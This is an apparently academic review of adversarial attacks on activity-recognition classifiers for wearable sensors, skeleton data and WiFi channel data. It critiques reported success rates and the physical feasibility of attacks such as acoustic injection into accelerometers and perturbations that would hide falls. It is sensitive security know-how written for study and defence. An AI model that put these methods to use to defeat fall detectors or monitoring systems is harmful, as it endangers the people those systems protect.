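The 2020 transferability study by Sah and Ghasemzadeh used accelerometer data from three datasets. In UCI HAR, people did six activities in a laboratory with a phone at the waist. In MHEALTH, ten people did twelve activities with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. In Daily Log, seven people went about their normal day with a phone and a watch, carrying them wherever they chose. All the data were sampled 50 times a second and split into 2.56-second windows.

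Attacks transferred less well between models on the everyday data than on UCI HAR. With the basic iterative method, untargeted attacks on the five models that the attacker had not used succeeded 80 to 86% of the time on MHEALTH and 52 to 80% on Daily Log. Attacks that aimed for "sitting" succeeded 5 to 72% of the time on MHEALTH and at most about 6% on Daily Log. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that noise in the unfiltered everyday recordings led the models to learn different patterns.

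The other three tests used a small convolutional network on raw windows, with five attack methods and budgets of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. For transfer between users, the source model was trained on data from half the people and the target model on data from the rest. Untargeted attacks transferred well on UCI HAR and MHEALTH and less well on Daily Log, where the models generalised badly even without an attack. The target model labelled only 34% of the other group's clean Daily Log windows correctly. Targeted attacks mostly failed on all three datasets.

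The table gives the highest scores for the remaining tests, across all methods and budgets.

| Source → target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Chest → left ankle | 40% | about 0% |
| Right wrist → chest | over 90% | 80% |
| Left ankle → right wrist | 98% | 0% |
| UCI HAR → MHEALTH | 40% | 0% |
| Daily Log → UCI HAR | 83% | 12% |

The high scores between datasets, 40% and 83%, both required a budget of 0.9, which is 45% of the full range. With a budget of 0.1, no untargeted attack from UCI HAR to MHEALTH scored above 0.2%, and the best from Daily Log to UCI HAR scored 25%.

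The often repeated range of 0 to 80% for transfer between sensors also comes from this study. The range covers all the tests of targeted attacks, and only the transfer from wrist to chest reached 80%. The survey says that transfer varies with "body placement and modality", but the study used only accelerometers, so it can't support the claim about modality.

The 80% is odd in other ways too. Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain it by the short distance between wrist and chest, but a swinging wrist moves very differently from a chest, and the untargeted attack from ankle to wrist scored even higher. They also found that perturbations transfer best where the target model classifies the source's clean data correctly. But the chest model labelled only 24% of clean wrist windows correctly, little better than the ankle model's 19% on chest data, where targeted transfer was close to zero. The chest model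 may have labelled many of the other clean wrist windows "sitting", the attack's target, in which case some of the 80% had nothing to do with the perturbation. The share of clean wrist windows that it labelled "sitting" would show whether this happened.

### Attacks through a single sensor

An attacker who has compromised a watch may have no access to the sensor on the ankle. Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether one sensor is enough. A recurrent network classified ten-second windows of MHEALTH's 23 channels, which form eight groups: three accelerometers, two gyroscopes, two magnetometers and an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The attack changed only one group, using PGD with momentum first, then a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack where PGD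 failed.

Altering the signal from any one of the eight sensors was enough to make the model report the activity the attacker chose. The attack success rate, the share of correctly classified windows that the attack moved to the chosen label, was 96.5% overall. It was highest for the ankle accelerometer, at 99.8%, and lowest for the wrist magnetometer, at 91%. Even altering only the heart signal (ECG) succeeded 92% of the time.

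The attack relied on a very large perturbation, with a PGD budget of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. MHEALTH's accelerometers measure from −6 to 6 g, so if the training data filled that range, the attack could change each sample by up to 7.2 g. If the data filled only a third of it, the limit would still be 2.4 g, which is more than the 1.4 g peaks a fall detector may look for.

Kurniawan and colleagues nevertheless call the perturbations stealthy, at 1.7% of the data range. They got this figure by dividing the average ℓ2 norm, 23.1, by a range of 1,359.75. But an ℓ2 norm combines the changes to all the entries, so it can't be compared with the range of one value. One three-axis sensor contributes 500 × 3 = 1,500 entries. If the norm is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the budget, the typical change per entry is 23.1/√1,500, or about 0.6, which is the entire budget and 60% of each channel's range.

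The attack also requires full knowledge of the model. It takes an average of 2.4 seconds per window on a high-end graphics card, while a new window begins every second. It also can't start until the ten-second window is complete, by which time a live system has already received the data. A generator that prepares changes in advance would avoid this delay. *Privacy on the Fly* (2025) proposes such a predictive network for mobile sensor data, to protect users' privacy. In a 2022 experiment described in the survey, an attacker who controlled one of three devices had to estimate the readings of the other two. The success rate ranged from 50 to 100%, depending on the pair of activities.

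The perturbations also depended on the sensor. A perturbation made for the chest accelerometer worked on the wrist accelerometer 34% of the time, and those made for the ECG worked on other sensors less than 3% of the time. An attacker who controls a different device from the one they planned for would have to make a new perturbation.

*STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026) attacked all 23 channels at once and trained a second model to choose among four attack methods. It succeeded on 95.2% of 500 windows, against 88.6% for PGD, 69% for Carlini–Wagner and 6% for FGSM. The comparison is uneven because STAR-RL had budgets of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and 2 for the activities that were hardest to attack, while FGSM's average norm of 32.17 over 11,500 entries corresponds to a budget of 0.3. STAR-RL also targeted the label that the model scored highest after the correct one, which is easier than changing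 a fall to a label of the attacker's choice.

*STAR-RL* was meant to hide its changes in the gyroscopes and magnetometers, whose signals are noisier. These sensors received 51.35% of the perturbation's energy, but they account for 12 of the 23 channels, or 52.2%, so the mechanism did no better than spreading the changes evenly. The Carlini–Wagner result, which Kurniawan presents only as a baseline, is much better evidence that small digital changes work than the headline results of either paper. Its average norm of 5.32 is about 0.05 standard deviations per entry, and it still changed 69% of the windows to the chosen label.

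There is little comparable evidence on newer models. The survey lists transformers for HAR among the emerging vulnerabilities that need study, and Kurniawan and colleagues leave them to future work. Wang and colleagues attacked the text given to a language model, so their results are weak evidence of how a model pretrained on motion data would respond to a changed signal. Models pretrained on motion data could make attacks easier to transfer. If many manufacturers build on the same public model, an attacker can download a model closely related to the target and avoid the differences in training data that caused most of Sah and Ghasemzadeh's targeted attacks to fail.

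### What sound can do to a motion sensor

All these attacks edit stored numbers. Sound is the best studied way for an outsider to change the readings of the chip itself. *Siren Song* (2025), which reports successful attacks on the accelerometers in extended-reality headsets, models the measured acceleration as the true acceleration plus a wave:

ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₀A₁ cos(2πFt + φ).

F is the frequency of the sound, φ is its phase, A₁ is the strength of its effect, and A₀ is the fraction of the sound that reaches the device. The false part adds to the true signal, as δ does in a digital attack.

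The sound vibrates much faster than people move, but the sensor's sampling can make it look slow. If each sample falls at nearly the same point in the wave's cycle, the readings rise and fall slowly. Researchers call this output biasing. In another attack, output control, the sound overloads the sensor's amplifier, which distorts the signal and leaves a constant shift in the readings.

In their 2017 WALNUT study, Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models and found 75% vulnerable to output biasing and 65% to output control. They used a five-dollar speaker to add false steps to a Fitbit, and steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone whose accelerometer controlled the car. *Light Commands* (2020), a study of laser attacks on voice assistants, describes WALNUT's control over accelerometers as precise.

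Tu and colleagues were more cautious in *Injected and Delivered* (2018), writing that the process is difficult to control in a complete device when the attacker has limited information about it. One reason is that sampling clocks drift. If a sensor samples 50 times a second, each sample catches a 5,000 Hz tone at the same point in its cycle, so the false reading is constant. If the clock runs 0.1% fast, the false reading instead swings up and down five times a second. Tu and colleagues developed ways to compensate for this drift and could influence 17 of the 25 devices they tested.

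A steady tone makes a gyroscope's reading alternate between positive and negative, so the false rotation largely cancels out. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes two attacks that avoid this cancellation. In a Side-Swing attack, the attacker makes the sound louder while it pushes the reading in the desired direction and quieter while it pushes the reading back. In a Switching attack, the attacker repeatedly shifts the sound's phase to keep the reading either positive or negative. Both produce a false net rotation, which is enough to mislead a device that tracks its orientation.

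### Could sound deliver a computed perturbation?

Injecting a computed perturbation takes much finer control than injecting a false step. In the linear fall detector with 384 inputs, moving every input by 0.1 in the attacker's best direction changed the score by 1.92. A single speaker sends the same sound to all three axes. If the sound pushes them equally and the signs of the weights follow no pattern, the largest achievable change is about half that, 0.96. If the attacker can also change the push only every half second, the largest change falls to about 0.22, not much more than the 0.1 from random noise.

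Louder sound could make up for this. A push nine times as strong would restore the full effect and still be less than 0.1 g in raw acceleration. Real classifiers may also be easier targets than this example, because their sensitivity to neighbouring samples is unlikely to be random. Kurniawan and colleagues found that most of their perturbations' energy was below 5 Hz, which is slow enough that an attacker might be able to approximate it with sound.

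Movement is the bigger problem. Sound at 5,000 Hz has a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, so moving the wrist 3.5 centimetres towards the speaker reverses the phase. With output biasing, this also reverses the direction of the false acceleration. A walking person's wrist swings much further than 3.5 centimetres several times in one window. Output control avoids the reversal because the shift it produces doesn't depend on the phase, but the size of that shift still varies with distance and with anything that covers the watch. The attacker would have to track the wrist closely or find a perturbation that works over a wide range of strengths.

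The difficulty also depends on the goal. A rhythmic signal is enough to make a resting wrist appear to walk, and its exact timing hardly matters. Hiding a fall is harder because the attacker has to counteract a large spike that lasts under a second and begins without warning. Sound already playing before the fall would have to work on whatever signal follows, and the wearer might well hear it.

Using sound to deliver a computed perturbation therefore looks unlikely to work on a moving wrist, but possible for a slow, fixed pattern on a device that stays still. The survey's statement that physical attacks on wearable IMUs are "entirely unvalidated" is too strong if it covers every kind of attack, and one of the survey's own tables lists the validation as "limited". The Fitbit experiment was a physical attack that changed a wearable's record of what the wearer had done, but neither it nor the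 headset experiments used a perturbation computed against a classifier. Both of Kurniawan's recent attack papers leave physical delivery to future work. No published experiment appears to have sent such a perturbation through a sensor on someone's body and changed the activity label.

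## Attacks on skeleton data and the requirement that a movement look natural

Anyone can play skeleton data back as a moving stick figure and see whether it moves like a person, which isn't possible with the raw signal from an accelerometer. Researchers who attack skeleton data therefore usually require the altered movement to look natural, a requirement that most of the studies on wearables lacked. The requirement also matters for physical attacks, because nobody can perform an anatomically impossible movement.

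### What makes a movement natural

Researchers break naturalness down into properties of the skeleton. Bones should keep their length, joints should stay within their anatomical range, and velocities and accelerations should remain close to those of the original recording. The whole movement should also resemble the movements people really make, a set called the motion manifold. Lengths, angles and accelerations can be computed directly from the joint coordinates. Resemblance to real movement is harder to measure, and some attacks estimate it with a neural network trained on recordings.

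A small example shows why a limit on position is not enough. Someone stands still in front of a camera that records 30 frames a second, and an attacker moves the wrist by 2 centimetres in a single frame. Three successive positions give the acceleration:

a ≈ (x₍ₜ₊₁₎ − 2x₍ₜ₎ + x₍ₜ₋₁₎) / Δt² = (0 − 2 × 0.02 + 0) × 30² = −36 m/s².

That acceleration is 3.7 g, about twice the peak that a fall produces at the wrist, and on playback it looks like a violent twitch. If the wrist instead drifts out by 2 centimetres and back over a full second, the added acceleration peaks at about 0.4 m/s², and a viewer will probably miss it. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm, and the drift has the larger ℓ2 norm because it alters about 30 frames instead of one. A bone-length check can also miss the twitch, because if the wrist moves at a right angle to a 25-centimetre forearm, the forearm lengthens by less than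 a millimetre.

How natural an attack has to look also depends on the sensor. Most studies use NTU60, a set of about 57,000 Kinect recordings of 60 actions. The joints in these recordings jitter even when the skeletons are unaltered, so a twitch that would stand out in studio motion-capture data can go unnoticed.

### Building the limits into the attack

*Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) presented CIASA, the first attack on graph networks that recognise actions from skeletons. CIASA takes repeated gradient steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. After each step, it clips every joint to within ε of its original position, then restores the bone lengths. Starting from the root of the skeleton, it moves each joint along its bone until the bone has its original length, and shifts all the joints further out by the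 same amount. The attack also penalises high accelerations and implausible poses. The pose penalty comes from a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell real skeletons from altered ones by the angles between their bones.

CIASA attacked ST-GCN, an early graph network. On NTU60, it made the network output the chosen label for 78 to 89% of sequences with a budget of 0.004, and for over 99% with 0.012. The physical size of these budgets is unclear, and 0.012 could mean anything from about 1 to 5 centimetres. The paper equates 0.02 with a twentieth of the average skeleton's height, which is about 8 centimetres for an adult, but Kinect coordinates are normally in metres, which would make 0.02 equal to 2 centimetres.

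CIASA can also attack by changing only one of four groups of joints, which worked on 60 to 93% of sequences with a budget of 0.04. In one example, it altered only the legs of a cheering person, and the model classified the movement as "kicking" with 96% confidence. The attack could move the feet by up to 0.25, which is plainly visible. Liu and colleagues argue that the change still escapes notice because people watching someone cheer look at the arms. This is a weaker standard than invisibility, and if the feet move far enough, "kicking" is no longer clearly the wrong label.

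*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines natural movement by numerical limits. Bone lengths may change by 1 to 3%, joint angles by about 6 to 12 degrees, and the speed of each joint by up to 10%. The attack minimises the classifier's score for the correct label plus a penalty for each broken limit, and the penalty's weight grows for as long as the limit stays broken. The speed limit makes it hard to disturb a joint that is nearly still, but it ignores direction, so a joint could zigzag at constant speed. The paper also proposes a defence that adds noise and then smooths the sequence.

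These limits hardly hinder an attacker who knows the model and accepts any wrong label. On NTU60, attacks by Zheng and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time against two networks, and still 92 to 99% of the time when the limits were enforced most strictly. The limits can make it much harder to force a specific label, but this depends heavily on the model. Against HCN, a convolutional network, strict enforcement reduced the success of targeted attacks from 100% to between 22 and 27%. On Kinetics, a dataset of 400 actions from YouTube videos, it fell from 90 to 17%. But targeted attacks on 2s-AGCN, a graph network that processes joints and bones in separate streams, succeeded 98% of the time on Kinetics even under the strictest setting.

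Penalising acceleration, as CIASA does, has a side effect: it also dampens jumps and other energetic movements. The SMART attack of Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, avoids this by comparing the altered movement's acceleration with that of the original. If q is the original sequence of joint positions, q̂ the altered one, and two primes denote acceleration, the attack minimises

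L = 0.4 · L_class + 0.6 · (0.3 · L_dyn + 0.7 · L_bone),

L_dyn = 0.6 · ‖q − q̂‖² + 0.4 · ‖q″ − q̂″‖².

L_class rewards a wrong label, and L_bone penalises changes in bone length. The acceleration term penalises departures from the original movement's acceleration, so an added twitch is penalised heavily and a slow drift only lightly. An energetic jump is not penalised if its acceleration stays the same.

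SMART succeeded 92 to 100% of the time across five models and three datasets when any wrong label counted as success, and 40 to 100% of the time when the model had to output a randomly chosen label. It concentrated its changes on the joints that were already moving fastest. Viewers found its results more natural than those of a variant that limited only the size of the position changes, although SMART's changes were generally larger.

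### An attack that sees only labels

Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Their attacker submits sequences and reads the labels that come back. The search runs backwards: it starts from a recording of some other action, which the model already labels differently, and drags it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Each round consists of

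1. a small random step sideways, to avoid getting stuck,
2. a step straight towards the original, and
3. a projection onto natural poses, in which a solver adjusts the joint angles so that bones keep their length, joints stay in range and accelerations match the original.

Whenever a step brings back the correct label, the attack tries a shorter one.

BASAR had a 100% success rate against three networks on three datasets. This result is not very informative, because the search starts from a sequence that already has a wrong label and can hardly fail. The naturalness of the final movement matters more. Diao and colleagues counted the results in which every frame respected the bone lengths and joint limits. The table gives the percentage of such results for attacks that accept any wrong label. HDM05 is a small, clean motion-capture dataset with five actors. MS-G3D is a graph network that uses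 joints and bones, and SGN also receives information about which joint is which.

| Target model | HDM05 | NTU60 |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.6% | 4.7% |
| MS-G3D | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| SGN | 60.5% | 29.0% |

The paper's conclusion that natural adversarial movements are "rather common" holds for ST-GCN on clean data, but in four of the six cases fewer than a third of the results qualified as natural. The test is strict, since a single bad frame disqualifies a sequence, and noise in the Kinect recordings probably explains part of the drop on NTU60. With a randomly chosen target label, the share that qualified ranged from zero to 57%.

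### What viewers noticed

SMART and BASAR both report user studies of their attacks, with 41 and 50 participants respectively. Participants watched six-second clips of stick figures. In one test they chose between the original label and the model's wrong label. In another they watched the original and a second clip side by side and reported whether they saw any difference.

| Result | SMART | BASAR |
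|---|---|---|
| Viewers chose the original label | 93% | 80% |
| Viewers saw no difference from the original | 82% | 90% |

The choice of label is the more important test, because the model is only wrong if the person is still doing the original action. For BASAR sequences that fooled SGN, viewers chose the original label just 67% of the time, which is below BASAR's average, and guessing would give 50%. Fooling SGN took much larger changes than fooling the other two models, and some of those changes seem to have turned the movement into a different action. In such cases the model's new label may be accurate.

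The side-by-side scores are probably somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues mixed in pairs of identical clips and excluded viewers who too often reported a difference. This removes people who answer at random, but a viewer who always says "no difference" passes the check and raises the score. But the comparison is also stricter than any an attacker would face, because nobody monitoring a real system has the unaltered movement for comparison.

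How noticeable the changes were also depended on the model under attack. Wang and colleagues tuned CIASA to the same success rate as SMART and showed viewers both. Against 2s-AGCN, viewers saw no difference in 81% of SMART's clips and 49% of CIASA's. The figure was 90% for both attacks against ST-GCN, but only 42% and 32% against an older recurrent network. Neither team tested viewers on NTU60, because the recordings jitter so much that people can't tell which ones are altered. This suggests that someone attacking a system with a cheap depth camera could take far less care to make the movement look natural.

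### Transfer to an unknown model

BASAR has to query its target model many times. In *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that attacks of this type can take tens of thousands of queries, which is slow and may raise suspicion. Their attack uses only unlabelled recordings, with no access to the model, its training data or any labels.

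The attacker first trains an encoder, a network that turns each sequence into a short code, so that two distorted copies of one sequence get similar codes. The attacker then groups the codes into 120 clusters. To attack a sequence, the attacker changes it so that its code moves away from its original position and towards the centres of distant clusters, in the hope that these contain other actions. The gradient also accounts for how a change in one frame affects the next two. In one comparison, this lowered a computed measure of visible distortion from 96 to 66.

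With a budget of 0.01, the strongest version changed the labels of 12 to 39% of NTU60 sequences, depending on the model, which is a lot for an attacker who knows so little. However, the encoder learned from the same recordings it later attacked, so the attacker had access to exactly what the camera recorded. These percentages also include changes to labels that were already wrong.

Attackers who do have training data can use a surrogate model, but early results for this approach vary widely. CIASA's perturbations, computed on ST-GCN, changed 88% of 2s-AGCN's labels. Zheng and colleagues, who set stricter limits, got only 16 to 33%. SMART's perturbations, computed on 2s-AGCN, succeeded about 98% of the time against three other networks but 3% of the time against MS-G3D. SGN was one of the three, but when the BASAR team repeated the attack on HDM05, it succeeded against SGN only 0.4% of the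 time.

In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) systematically tested how well attacks transfer between models. Their benchmark, RobustBenchHAR, covers seven models, ten attacks and three datasets, and gives every attack 200 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.01. CIASA's perturbations, made against ST-GCN, fooled 2s-AGCN 3.4% of the time, compared with 88% in the CIASA paper at a nearly identical nominal budget.

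| Attack | Transfer in its own paper | Average in the TASAR benchmark (NTU60 and NTU120) |
|---|---|---|
| CIASA | 86–93% | 11% |
| Constrained optimisation (2020) | 16–33% | not tested |
| SMART | 3–98% | 12% |
| Hard no-box attack, NTU60 | 12–39% | not tested |
| TASAR | 15–67% | 35.5% |

SMART's rate probably dropped because the original attack had no fixed limit on the size of its changes, while the benchmark imposes one. CIASA always had a limit, so its drop is harder to explain, though differences in preprocessing may have changed what a budget of 0.01 means. The lower rates are more trustworthy, at least for SMART, because Lu and colleagues also measured rates far below 98%, and He Wang, SMART's lead author, co-wrote both later papers.

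Diao and colleagues also offer an explanation for poor transfer. When a surrogate's loss is plotted against small changes in its weights, the surface is much more jagged for skeleton models than for an image classifier. A perturbation that exploits a narrow spike on one model's surface is unlikely to work on another model, because the other surface is unlikely to have the same spike. TASAR therefore smooths the surrogate's loss surface. It freezes the trained network, attaches three tiny networks to its output, makes 20 slightly randomised copies of each, and follows the combined gradient of all 60. It also uses the frame-to-frame gradient from the no-box attack.

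The explanation fits the results, since CTR-GCN, a graph network with a smoother surface than ST-GCN, was also the better surrogate on both datasets. It is less certain that the frame-to-frame gradient helps. The paper reports that it does so consistently, but a table of results without it contains exactly the same five success rates as the table for the full attack, so one of the tables must be mislabeled.

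TASAR's average success rate was three times SMART's, but about two thirds of its perturbations still failed. In targeted attacks, TASAR produced the chosen label only 7 to 9% of the time. SMART did so 1 to 2% of the time, about the same as picking one of the 60 classes at random. An attacker who wants an unknown model to label a kick as "drinking water" would therefore usually fail, even with direct access to the joint coordinates.

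### Letting a motion generator make the change

In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (June 2026), Chang, Zhou and colleagues argue that all these attacks add something like noise, which will become easier to see as skeleton recordings improve. Their attack computes its changes with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to recover realistic movements from noisy ones, given an action label. In each round, the attack adds noise to the original movement and to the current altered version. The diffusion model then takes one denoising step on each, using the true label for the original and a randomly chosen wrong label for the altered version. The difference between the two results becomes the next change.

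In a black-box test on 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset of 100 movement styles, this attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on average, against 45.7% for TASAR. It also scored far better on a new measure of naturalness, 17 against 52.5, where lower is better. The measure averages the fourth derivative of the joint positions over time, which strongly magnifies jitter. (As printed, the formula would let positive and negative values cancel, so the calculation presumably uses magnitudes.)

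It is too early to conclude that transfer is now easy. TASAR's perturbations normally have to stay within a fixed distance of the original, and the new attack has no such limit. According to the text, the attack minimises a distance from the original, but the published algorithm adds the gradient of that distance, which would push the movement further away. This may be a misprint. The attack also steers the movement towards a realistic example of another class, so the altered movement may actually belong to that class. Chang and colleagues asked viewers which clips looked attacked, and viewers suspected theirs least. They don't report asking viewers which action or style they saw, which was the test that revealed BASAR's problem with SGN.

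The attacker also needs more than "black-box" suggests, because training the diffusion model takes labelled recordings of the same kind. The gain in naturalness almost disappeared on NTU60, where the new attack scored 396 and an ordinary iterative gradient attack scored 399. If the recordings are already noisy, an attacker gains little from a noise-free perturbation.

### From the joint file to the camera

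All the success rates so far are for attacks that edit the joint coordinates after pose estimation. These edits leave the video unchanged, so a guard watching it still sees the kick, however natural the altered skeleton looks. Naturalness matters most in systems that discard the video to protect privacy, where the skeleton is the only record anyone can check.

An attacker without access to the joint coordinates could alter the video, or the scene being filmed, so that the pose estimator outputs the wrong coordinates. The attacks above compute where the joints should appear, but not which pixels or clothing would make a pose estimator place them there. Finding those is a second adversarial problem, which the attacker has to solve for every frame.

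The remaining option is to perform the altered movement. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They altered 240 NTU60 sequences, mainly by changing the movement of selected limbs, and used computer graphics to render each one as a video of a realistic person. The pose estimator VNect recovered skeletons from the videos, and ST-GCN classified them. Accuracy was 53.3% on videos of the original movements and 38.9% on videos of the altered ones.

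Some of the effect therefore survived rendering and pose estimation. But ST-GCN normally scores 88.3% on this dataset, so converting the skeletons to video and back lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points by itself, more than twice the further 14 points lost to the attack. The attack also had less control over the label. In the paper's example, the model classified a throw as "back pain", which was not the target label. The paper did not compare the attack with random limb movements of the same size, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the computed perturbation and how much from the figures' odd movement. A more accurate pose estimator would probably preserve more of the perturbation, but it would also make fewer errors on ordinary movements.

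A person can't follow coordinates exactly, as a rendered figure does. Zheng and colleagues call their perturbations "reproducible" because these stay within the body's limits. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), an extended version of the BASAR paper, states that people could theoretically perform BASAR's natural results, but that a real attack would depend on the system. None of the papers on these attacks reports a test with a human performer. A movement within anatomical limits may still be one that nobody could make on purpose.

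It seems very unlikely that a person could perform centimetre-scale changes to a movement accurately. A perturbation of 25 joints at 30 frames a second specifies 2,250 coordinates every second, and people need at least a tenth of a second, or three frames, to correct a movement by sight. The performer would also have to repeat the original movement just as precisely, because the attack computed its changes for one recording, and two kicks by the same person almost certainly differ by more than a centimetre. Jitter from the camera or pose estimator would add further variation.

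An attacker who has to perform the movement could more realistically make a slow, coarse change, such as holding one elbow 10 centimetres higher throughout. They would have to find a change that works across many repetitions of the movement, and it would be visible. The backdoor experiments of Zheng, Yu and colleagues showed that people can produce such movements reliably, but a model without a backdoor hasn't learned to respond to them. Performing the attack also only suits people who want to disguise their own deliberate actions, since nobody can plan how they move in an accidental fall.

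## Attacks on recorded WiFi channel data and the effect of physical constraints

People can't check whether a movement looks natural by playing back WiFi channel data, so most researchers who attack this data limit only the perturbation's energy, expressed in decibels. A few also require the perturbation to resemble an effect that a room could have on a radio signal, which greatly reduces how often the attacks succeed.

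### What a budget in decibels allows

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes treat the perturbation as noise and set the budget as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the PSR with its sign reversed:

PSR = 10 log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²) = −SNR.

Here ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. Solving for the perturbation gives ‖δ‖ = 10^(−SNR/20) · ‖x‖, so a lower SNR allows a larger change.

| SNR | Perturbation's power relative to the signal's | Perturbation's norm relative to the signal's |
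|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| 5 dB | 32% | 56% |

If all the entries in a recording are about the same size, a perturbation with 10% of the signal's power (10 dB) is enough to set 10% of the entries to zero. In a four-second recording, that erases 0.4 seconds, which is nearly all of a short fall. At 5 dB, the attacker could erase about 1.3 seconds. A perturbation at 40 dB can fairly be called small, but that description is hard to defend at 10 dB or below.

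The advantage of an aligned perturbation over random noise grows with the number of entries in a recording. It is nearly 20-fold in the linear fall detector. Recordings in one common dataset have 3 antenna pairs, 114 subcarriers and 500 packets, or 171,000 entries, which raises the advantage to √171,000, or about 414-fold. Even at 20 dB, an aligned perturbation can therefore do much more harm than ordinary noise of the same strength, which WiFi links tolerate and a radio engineer might find unremarkable.

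As with acceleration data, the physical size of the change depends on the processing. Suppose the amplitude on each subcarrier averages 20 units, mostly from the direct path and the walls, and varies with a standard deviation of 2. A budget of 20 dB on the raw data allows a typical change of about 2 units. If the software first subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the same budget allows only 0.2 units. In an earlier version of their paper, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes standardised each subcarrier and let the attacker edit the processed data, so their budgets probably correspond to the smaller change.

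### Attacks on stored recordings

Digital attacks on WiFi activity recognition date back to at least 2021, when *Adversarial Human Activity Recognition Using Wi-Fi CSI* (Ambalkar, Wang and Mao) examined their effect on a deep neural network. *WiCAM* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presented an attack meant to be imperceptible. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe it as a black-box attack that uses a surrogate model, and as one of the few that account for the physics of the radio channel.

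In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues later tested digital attacks on hand gesture recognition, using two public datasets, SignFi and Widar. Their best untargeted white-box attack succeeded 97% of the time and their best targeted one 82%. Universal perturbations, which an attacker can prepare without seeing the live input, succeeded 95.6% of the time. In a harder test, the attacker could overhear the sensing signals but did not know which gestures the system recognised. The attacker clustered the signals, trained a surrogate model using the clusters as labels, and still succeeded 80% of the time on average.

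Yin and colleagues want a weak perturbation because a stronger one causes more errors in the WiFi link, which could reveal the attacker. This reason applies to an attacker who transmits, but theirs edits the model's input directly, which has no effect on the link.

### The benchmark and its constraints

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran the most systematic comparison. The latest version of their benchmark covers five neural network architectures, four public datasets, and the tasks of recognising activities and identifying people. They ran white-box, transfer and universal attacks with and without physical constraints, and also tested defences. They chose to make all the attacks digital, which gives the attacker the most control and so shows the upper limit of the damage.

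The earlier version, which used three datasets and six models, is still useful because some of its results contradict the later conclusions. Its white-box attacks were PGD, with 100 steps from each of five starting points, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary. It describes the physical constraints as a series of operations on the perturbation, which the attack repeats after every step:

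1. **Correlation across frequency.** Echoes in a room affect neighbouring subcarriers in similar ways, so the operation blends each subcarrier's perturbation with those of its neighbours.
2. **Smoothness in time.** A blur along the time axis removes changes that are too fast for the channel.
3. **Correlation across antennas.** Receiving antennas pick up partly the same paths, so a change on one has to appear partly on the others.
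4. **Energy limit.** The result is rescaled to the chosen budget.

For the first operation, one of the two formulas in the paper gives subcarriers at frequencies fᵢ and fⱼ the correlation

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−(2πτ|fᵢ − fⱼ|)²),

where τ is the delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the echoes arrive. Take a delay spread of 50 nanoseconds, which is plausible indoors, and subcarriers 312.5 kHz apart. The correlation between neighbours is then 0.99, while at a distance of 5 MHz it is only 0.08. A perturbation that alternates between up and down from one subcarrier to the next almost cancels out, whereas one that rises and falls slowly across the band survives.

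The blur in time has a similar justification. At 1,000 packets a second, a perturbation that changes sign with every packet oscillates at 500 Hz, far above the roughly 33 Hz that a body moving at 1 m/s can produce at 5 GHz.

The white-box attack also included a penalty for statistical differences between a batch of perturbed recordings and clean ones. The energy limit, by contrast, does not disadvantage the constrained attack, because every perturbation is rescaled to the full budget. When the constrained attack fails, it is because the perturbation's energy has the wrong pattern. In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses this dependence on pattern, because shuffling an adversarial perturbation leaves its size unchanged but destroys most of its effect on the model.

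### How much of the success survived

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measure attack success as the share of inputs that the model labels wrongly after the perturbation. In the latest version of their paper, the constraints reduced white-box success on activity recognition from 53.5% to 27.1% on the NTU-Fi dataset and from 75.4% to 19.3% on CSI-Bench. The perturbations also took more computation to produce under the constraints. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unconstrained attacks on features make these systems look substantially more vulnerable over the air than they are.

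That conclusion is very likely right in direction, since adding constraints can't make an attacker more successful. But the constrained attacks still succeed fairly often, and a monitoring system that mislabelled one in every four or five activities under attack would be of little use for detecting falls.

In the earlier version, the constraints seemed to stop the attacks almost completely. Average white-box success on both activity datasets fell to 0.2%, and even the largest perturbations, at 10 dB, succeeded at most 5% of the time. These figures must exclude recordings that the models misclassified without an attack, because that error rate was several times higher than 0.2%. The later rates of 19 and 27% come from other models and data, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But the earlier version's results for universal perturbations already gave reason to doubt the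 0.2%.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes computed these universal perturbations in four ways, all at 10 dB. The table shows averages over all models and the three datasets.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 48.3% |
| Updates averaged over each batch of recordings | 31.7% |
| Channel correlations preserved | 22.4% |
| Both | 0.8% |

They present the last row as the effect of realism. But averaging the updates is only a way of computing the perturbation, and attackers are not physically required to use it. With the channel correlations as the only constraint, the rate was 22.4%, a little under half the unconstrained rate, which is close to what the later version found for white-box attacks on NTU-Fi.

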